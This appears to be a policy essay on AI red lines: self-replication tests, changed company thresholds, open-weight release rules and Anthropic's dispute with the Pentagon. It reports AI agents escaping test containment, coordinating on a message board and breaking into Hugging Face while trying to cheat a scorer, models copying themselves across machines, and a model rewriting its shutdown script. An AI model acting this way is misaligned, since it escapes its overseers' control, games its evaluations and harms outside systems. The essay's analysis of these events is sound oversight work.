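| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 46 of 82 | 33% |
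| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | Its own | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | Its own | 11 of 59 | 33% |

Each model had only a few dozen runs, but the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, since someone may find a way around them. Counting refusals, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of its runs because it refused so often.

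These rates are weak evidence of how models would fare against a well-run network. Each practice server had one easy flaw and no other defences, and the researchers told the models what to do. The closed models also had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead, which Opus 4.6 did in 81% of attempts. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which protects them much better than the researchers protected their servers.

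The open models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next. The researchers had prepared all four machines, each with an expensive AI chip that an ordinary web server lacks, and they stopped the chain after the fourth. In a separate test of longer chains, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

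The Global Call rules out any system "capable of replicating itself" without explicit human authorization, but its wording doesn't settle whether Qwen crosses that line. The researchers authorized everything Qwen did, so someone could argue that it doesn't. But the wording concerns what a system is capable of, and a model that can copy itself after one prompt may not need that prompt to come from someone with the authority to give it.

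### How the company thresholds changed

Anthropic removed its autonomous replication threshold in two steps. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 of its policy, in 2024, changed replication from a trigger for ASL-3 protections to a "checkpoint" that did not require them. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether and also dropped the company's promise to pause.

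In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split up the old framework's model autonomy category, which had covered several abilities. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds that can delay a release or stop development. Autonomous replication became a research category, so OpenAI studies it, but a high score does not by itself block release or development.

OpenAI requires a risk to meet five criteria before it becomes a tracked category. The risk must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable, the threat must be severe, and the harm must be new and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said that its account of how replication would cause such harm was "not yet sufficiently mature", and that replication "could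 qualify in the future".

Here are the two histories side by side. The results for Opus and GPT-5.4 appear under each model's release year, although Air and colleagues published them in May 2026.

| Year | Measured ability | Company policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | Anthropic and OpenAI both name replication in their first frameworks |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 and o1 manage only a few component tasks | Anthropic turns its trigger into a checkpoint |
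| 2025 | 11 of 32 open systems copy themselves to a machine they can already reach; Opus 4 succeeds in 6% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 16% | OpenAI moves replication to a research category |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 succeeds in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33% | Anthropic drops replication from its ASL-3 thresholds |

The limit has not disappeared everywhere, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek treats replication as a risk domain in its own policy.

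### Dropped because models were close, or replaced by something better?

Anthropic dropped the threshold in the month it released Opus 4.6. The timing could raise suspicion, because a company whose models are about to reach a threshold has an obvious motive to remove it. In this case, the limit became looser as the ability grew.

The earlier changes fit that explanation less well. When Anthropic downgraded replication in 2024, published tests suggested that leading models were still bad at it, and the following year Opus 4 mostly failed even the easy version. GPT-5 came out four months after OpenAI's change and failed all 47 of its runs. Neither company seems to have been responding to an immediate problem, though they may have expected one, since both forecast what their models will be able to do.

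The final removal may also have mattered less than it appears. Anthropic had been running the ASL-3 protections since May 2025 for other reasons and planned to keep them, so a trigger for them would have added little.

The more charitable reading is that replication was a poor proxy for danger. Copying alone hurts nobody, and the damage depends on what the copies do. Testing whether a model can attack well-defended systems, speed up AI research or get around its safeguards might reveal more about how dangerous it is. OpenAI kept thresholds for the first two. The cybersecurity threshold led the company to pause work on its Astra model in August 2026, because the model might have reached the "Critical" level. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and said that this required stronger safeguards.

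But the replacement leaves a gap. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication excludes harm that relies on abilities from a tracked category, so OpenAI would handle a model that spreads by hacking under its cybersecurity thresholds. A model can reach the lower of the two, "High", by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery of useful flaws. The practice servers in Air and colleagues' study were not hardened. A model could perhaps spread across thousands of badly protected machines without reaching either threshold.

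OpenAI's stated reason is also weaker than it looks. Not yet understanding how replication would cause a disaster is a reason to study it, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. A more cautious company could have kept the old threshold until it finished the research.

Several kinds of evidence would help decide between the two readings. Internal forecasts from 2024 and 2025 would show whether the companies expected to reach the threshold soon. Running the same models through the old replication tests and the new thresholds would show whether the new thresholds trigger precautions at least as early. OpenAI's next revision of its framework will also provide evidence. The framework lists one potential response to replication, which is to make it a tracked category. If the revision still classes replication as a subject for research, OpenAI will need a better reason than it had in 2025,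 because researchers can now measure the ability and have shown a plausible way for it to spread.

On present evidence, the charitable reading seems right for OpenAI's change, while Anthropic's final step fits both readings. The word "erosion" is also doubtful, because no replication threshold is known to have delayed a model. Implementation has weakened, however, since two of the companies that had built a limit on replication into their rules have undone it.

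### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents in environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. They got out and, over several days, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR and the safety organization Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for clues about how the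 automated scorer worked so that they could cheat by fooling it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stolen credentials and data, not copies of a model running on outside computers, so the incident was not replication. It is still relevant to two limits of the laboratory studies, because Hugging Face was a real company with real defences and nobody had told the agents to attack it. Many of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, although some refused.

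The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI had switched off protections that its public products have. When it later added the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

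The weeks before the attack resemble what Vaughan found at NASA. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agent activity caused an outage. The security team, which did not know the significance of the earlier signs, closed some gaps and let testing resume. Within days, the agents found new ways out. OpenAI says its monitoring system for models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned it on for these tests.

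### How developers and governments responded

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". An offender who says this accepts the norm, which is a better sign than Assad's denials. The company also accepted delays and extra expense. It quarantined the internal model, paused training for about two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also made monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing bill, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

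One new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue an activity, unlike at NASA in 1986. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In September, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into a public health statistics portal in June but had seen no personal information. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways, and a day later it paused training of its most advanced models. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Delaying a finished product is expensive, so the delay is stronger evidence of restraint than a conditional offer to slow down.

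In August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The new version could make replication a tracked category again, or it could make the rules easier to satisfy just as a model reaches their highest level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, outlines the company's approach, starting with containing models during research, then monitoring them in internal use and protecting against misuse after release. Rules of this kind limit where a model can act, regardless of its capabilities, so they would also cover attempts at replication if the containment works.

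Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In August, fifteen US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records because it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Alabama and later California issued subpoenas. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, thinks much of the wider political activity may be "churn" but that some of it could have real effects.

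The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The office had gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act only in August. Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

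Third-party reactions suggest that the norm that developers must keep their models contained is fairly healthy, at least when a breach has an identifiable victim. The law is less certain. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. A model that quietly copied itself to a rented server and damaged nothing could be a harder case, because there would be no victim to complain.

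## Open release of dangerous model weights

OpenAI could quarantine the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because the model's weights had stayed on the company's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model privately and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some people therefore want a red line against publishing the weights of any model that could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

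Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a model, but agreeing on which models are too dangerous to publish is much harder. Developers have often judged the danger of a new model by comparing it with models already available, so the baseline changes whenever somebody publishes a stronger one.

### What publication changes

A company that hosts a model can filter questions and answers, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. The published model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but someone with the weights can often remove them with further training.

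Publishing a dangerous model's weights also limits how others can respond to the violation. Governments that objected to Syria's chemical weapons could at least send inspectors to watch the weapons being destroyed. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, protests and penalties can only discourage future releases.

The danger from a published model may fade. Defenders can patch the flaws an old model can find, though defences against a new virus take much longer to build. Large models are also expensive to run. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Hardly anybody could run one at home, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

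Each release also lowers the marginal risk of publishing a similar model, so other developers have less reason to hold theirs back. Companies also face commercial pressure to release weights, because they struggle to charge for a model when rivals give away something similar. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts how the Chinese technology company Baidu kept its models closed but later began publishing the weights of some of its flagship models.

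### The two tests OpenAI used for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as they could, using biology tasks with web browsing and a set of hacking challenges, to estimate how much harm a determined user could do with it. This test is more realistic than checking whether the original model refuses forbidden requests, because an attacker with the weights could do the same training.

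The researchers found that the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" threshold for biology and cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. They also found that, compared with the best open models from other developers, it might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public, without advancing them substantially.

The first comparison uses a threshold that stays fixed unless OpenAI revises it, while the second gets easier to pass each time another company publishes a strong model. Both supported releasing gpt-oss, so OpenAI did not have to decide what to do with a model that exceeds the threshold but is no more dangerous than models people can already download.

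### Kimi K3 and the shrinking lag

Other developers published powerful models with less preparation. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. It launched a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave outsiders eleven days to test it before the weights came out.

The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. In another, they had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

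| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker wants | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model for hacking in June. On ExploitBench's overall score, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 got 32% and GLM-5.2 got 24%. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

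UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the single complete attack that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if instructed to and given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Publishing Kimi K3's weights therefore removed little working protection against hacking. But it did remove Moonshot's chance to add better safeguards later and to ban people who misused the model.

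Moonshot published the weights that month. Neither institute had the power to stop a Chinese company from doing so, and no agreed rule defined what result would have been too dangerous. The Global Call's example of a red line rules out the uncontrolled release of "cyber-attack agents" that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Moonshot could say that Kimi K3 falls well short of that, and a critic could answer that some small water companies also have weakly defended networks. Vague red lines invite disputes like this about whether they apply.

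From tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and did relatively worse on the long ones. The estimate does not cover Kimi K3.

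Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. If the lag stayed the same, open models would match them between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict this, because open developers may be unable to make such a large jump as quickly.

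### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer of open models, published a 12-page summary of its rules for managing severe risks. It repeated its commitment to open weights but said for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights. The rules cover four risk domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, including self-replication.

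According to 赵's Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), DeepSeek assesses what a model can do in each domain, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Hosted and downloadable versions need separate approval, so a model that is safe enough for DeepSeek's website may still be too dangerous to release for download.

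Before publishing a model's weights, a company must test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, because testing only the hosted version can miss dangerous behaviour. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off.

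Turning off the filters is still a weaker test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because the refusals trained into the weights stay in place. AISI found these refusals easy to get past in DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again until it complied.

DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers, separately for each domain:

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
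|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as the strongest open model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a sufficient, documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

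Rating each domain separately prevents a company from hiding one dangerous skill in a middling average. A model could be rated L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be organizationally independent of those who manage its release. This helps protect against the pressure that Vaughan found at NASA, but the committee that makes the decision still consists of DeepSeek's own staff, some of whom presumably want the model released.

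### Which parts of the policy move

The boundaries between the tiers depend on what other companies release. The boundary between L1 and L2 rises when anyone publishes a stronger open model, and the boundary between L2 and L3 rises when a closed developer releases a stronger model.

The release of Kimi K3 shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that in July DeepSeek had a model that scored 30% on ExploitBench, and rated hacking ability by that test alone. The model would have been L2 while the best open model on the test was GLM-5.2, at 24%. It would have dropped to L1 once Moonshot published Kimi K3, which scored 32%. It would then no longer have needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although it could do the same damage as before.

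The red lines are the part of the policy closest to an absolute limit. DeepSeek took them from a risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), explains that there are five kinds, each describing a dangerous combination of where people use the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. By this standard, a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if a rival had already published a similar one.

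The policy applies this limit most explicitly to L3 models, whose weights DeepSeek may not publish without a sufficient safety margin. L2 models also need a red-line analysis. L1 models do not, so the main absolute protection left is DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, which 程 reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

The exemption for L1 would do little harm if every open developer followed the same policy honestly. Any model stronger than the current strongest open model would be at least L2, so it would have to pass a red-line analysis before release. The strongest open model could then never cross a red line, and neither could the weaker models in L1. This would also prevent the gradual build-up of risk that a pure marginal-risk rule allows, because each new strongest model would be compared with the same red line.

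If a single developer publishes a model beyond the red line, the protection weakens for everyone else, because every slightly weaker model then counts as L1 and DeepSeek could publish it after the usual evaluation. The policy therefore works best if other companies adopt it, and it gives each of them some reason to wait for a less careful rival to publish first.

Even then, the tiers could delay a dangerous release. If open models continue to trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a model that DeepSeek holds back as L3 might fall to L1 within a year or so, as the other open developers catch up. Defenders could use that time to fix flaws in their software. A delay would help much less against biological weapons, because months are not enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

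DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to apply its red lines and sets no numerical limits. It records the safety margin for an L3 model internally and does not commit to publishing the full analysis. The documents that accompany each new model will state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. But outsiders could not easily check whether a "sufficient" margin had become smaller from one model to the next, so an absolute limit could erode without any change to its wording.

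A day after the policy appeared, Guancha noticed that DeepSeek had removed the file from its website. DeepSeek may have taken the file down to correct a mistake, so the removal alone does not mean the company has abandoned the policy. Users had saved copies and shared them on social media, but if DeepSeek never puts the policy back, it will be harder to hold the company to it.

### The argument over openness

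The debate became heated in July 2026, after reports that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied with a statement summarizing the letter's main arguments, some of which he accepts. The companies argued that open weights let more people take part in the AI economy, increase competition and give customers more control. They also argued that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers.

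Some of this is well supported. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A business that builds a product on an open model does not have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model. AISI adds that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights.

It is less clear whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (2026), Wei argues from the Hugging Face attack that closed models are not inherently safer. The attackers were agents running on OpenAI's closed models, and Wei credits a Chinese model with helping to stop them. The incident counts against the view that keeping weights private is enough. But it shows only that one open model helped one capable defender, and we can infer little from it about what thousands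 of less well-intentioned users might do with a stronger model.

Amodei doubts that broad access generally favours defenders. He worries most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while defending against it would take years. He thinks rigorous testing before release should settle such questions.

Anthropic says governments should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones, such as those from most start-ups and universities. Amodei says the company has never wanted to ban open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because the ban probably wouldn't apply to them. It would protect American AI companies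 from competition, which he says has never been his aim.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its rivals have some reason to be suspicious. A testing rule could burden open developers more, since they can't promise to filter or monitor their models after release. But if the lack of these safeguards makes an open model more dangerous, a fair test should reflect it. The proposal's more serious problem is that testing alone doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. Two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3, and Moonshot published it anyway. A testing requirement becomes a red line only if somebody also decides which results are unacceptable and can block a release. For any open model that fails, this would amount to a ban.

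Others think openness is worth some added risk. OpenAI made that choice when it released gpt-oss, even though the model might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available to the public. DeepSeek's policy also weighs possible misuse against the benefits to defenders.

An example shows when this could be reasonable. Suppose people will use a model for five years. It would bring 10 units of benefit a year as a hosted service and 14 as an open model, because more people can adapt an open model. There is some chance that it also turns out to cause 100 units of harm a year. The developer would discover the harm after a year and could then withdraw the hosted version, but the open version would cause harm for all five years.

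| Chance that the model proves harmful | Expected value if hosted | Expected value if open |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47.2 | 60 |
| 5% | 43 | 45 |
| 10% | 36 | 20 |

Publishing the weights is better if the chance of serious harm is below about 5.6%, and worse if it is above that. Most of the disagreement between Anthropic and the letter's supporters is probably about how likely real models are to cause serious harm, and the answer could differ between hacking and biology. The example also assumes that no other public model can do the same harm. If one can, publishing adds less risk and looks better at every level of risk.

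### What the American and Chinese governments want

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said that it would support open models and that developers should decide whether to publish their weights. A year later it was moving toward safety testing before release, according to Amodei, while some officials were considering the ban on Chinese models. Such a ban would not cover dangerous American models, so it would do little to establish a red line on dangerous weights.

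China's government faces a conflict between security and industrial success. Its companies have gained users around the world by giving their models away, and restrictions could take away that advantage. In July 2026, as GLM-5.2 closed in on the best American models, policy analysts warned that Chinese regulation might soon change (Shen, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026). DeepSeek presents its policy as an internal framework, but a company that expects regulation has a reason to write its own rules first, in the hope that officials will copy them.

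Amodei points out that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. A limit on publishing models that could help someone make these weapons would mainly benefit the people a terrorist might attack, who live in both China and the United States. Hacking is harder to agree on because both governments value it as a weapon.

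### Whether a norm is forming

Several Chinese developers became more cautious within a few months. In January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation. In October, it said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have since announced similar measures.

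MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, went further with its M4 model in December. The company reported that M4 could break some published encryption schemes not previously known to have been broken, and could find serious unknown flaws in widely used software. M4 also managed to attack MiniMax's own systems during testing, so the company strengthened them. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

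These decisions look like the start of a norm, in contrast to Anthropic's retreat on pausing. Fierce competitors have begun to treat an open model's hacking ability as something they should measure and reduce. But MiniMax's arrangement could also serve China's interest in keeping a powerful tool at home, so its restraint may not reflect concern for everyone's safety.

It is also uncertain how much protection such changes give. Reducing a model's hacking ability is more useful than training it to refuse, because it leaves less for an attacker to unlock. An attacker with the weights could still try to train the ability back in, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Moonshot and MiniMax could let outside testers attempt this before they publish a model. The restriction gives little protection if restoring the ability takes a few hundred dollars and a weekend, but it makes the public version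 much safer if restoring the ability costs nearly as much as training a new model.

An expectation seems to be forming that developers should test a powerful model, and perhaps weaken it, before publishing its weights. But developers have not agreed on a level of danger at which nobody should publish. DeepSeek's red lines come closest to such a limit, and their first real test will be an L3 model that the company could profitably release. If DeepSeek withheld that model while a rival published one, that would be good evidence that the limit holds.

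Some of the pressure on DeepSeek comes from its own supporters. After it published the policy, many developers worried that it might stop releasing open models. A norm against dangerous releases needs people who object to them, but so far DeepSeek has heard at least as much from people who fear that it will release too little.

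## Limits on military use under government pressure

Developers can pressure an AI company by complaining or switching to a rival, but a government can also cancel the company's contracts and order other firms to stop dealing with it. The American government did this to Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. By then, the leading American AI companies, including Anthropic, had loosened older and broader limits without being forced to.

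### From bans on military work to defence contracts

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". On 4 February 2025 it deleted both promises. Google now commits to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The executives who announced the change cited global competition for AI leadership.

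OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024. The company then quietly removed the ban on military use, The Intercept (2024) reported, but still told users not to develop weapons. That December it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to help defend against drones.

Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Meta kept that wording but exempted American national security agencies and their contractors.

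Anthropic also made exceptions for government users. In June 2024 it let some government agencies use its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on "the design or use of weapons" and "malicious cyber operations". By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

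Each of these changes was defensible, and a company can have good reasons to help defend a democracy. Together, the changes replaced a general expectation that AI companies would stay out of warfare with a short list of forbidden uses. Google's change was erosion in the strict sense because its old limit had cost it a contract. OpenAI's ban is a weaker example because there is little public evidence that it ever led the company to turn away a customer.

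### The Pentagon's demand

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet be relied on in combat without human supervision, and a mistake could be grave. He argued that surveillance law was out of date. For example, officials can buy location records that companies collect from phones, and an AI model could combine millions of them into profiles of everyone in a city. A promise to obey the law does not prevent this if no law prohibits it.

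On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, the same day Anthropic published the policy dropping its promise to pause. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language.

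He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Negotiations continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei by email, "I think we are very close here".

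More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That forecast came from a party to the case, and a judge blocked the measures within a month, so the actual loss was probably much smaller. The refusal also won Anthropic support from users, who made Claude the most popular app in Apple's store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder.

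Max Tegmark, who heads the institute behind the AI Safety Index, told The National (2026) in March that AI companies have voluntary red lines and "keep breaking them". Anthropic's retreat on pausing supports his claim, but its refusal that same week is one of the clearest cases of an AI company accepting a large loss to keep a limit.

### The government's case

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best argument for the Pentagon, which is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

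Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander would not want to depend on a supplier answering the phone. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic was also prepared to set its limits aside in some cases, so they were less absolute than its public statements suggested.

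Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

These concerns justify switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but they don't explain why a contractor that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounting. Hegseth disputed a company's authority to forbid autonomous killing and mass surveillance, but he didn't defend either practice, so the dispute did more damage to Anthropic than to the norm against these uses.

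### Two courts reach different answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue in her court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She noted that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same two limits were in force.

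The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority thought good intentions made no difference, since the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might be unable to alter an installed model, but it trains its restrictions into each new version, and the military will need new versions. The judges added that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

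The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

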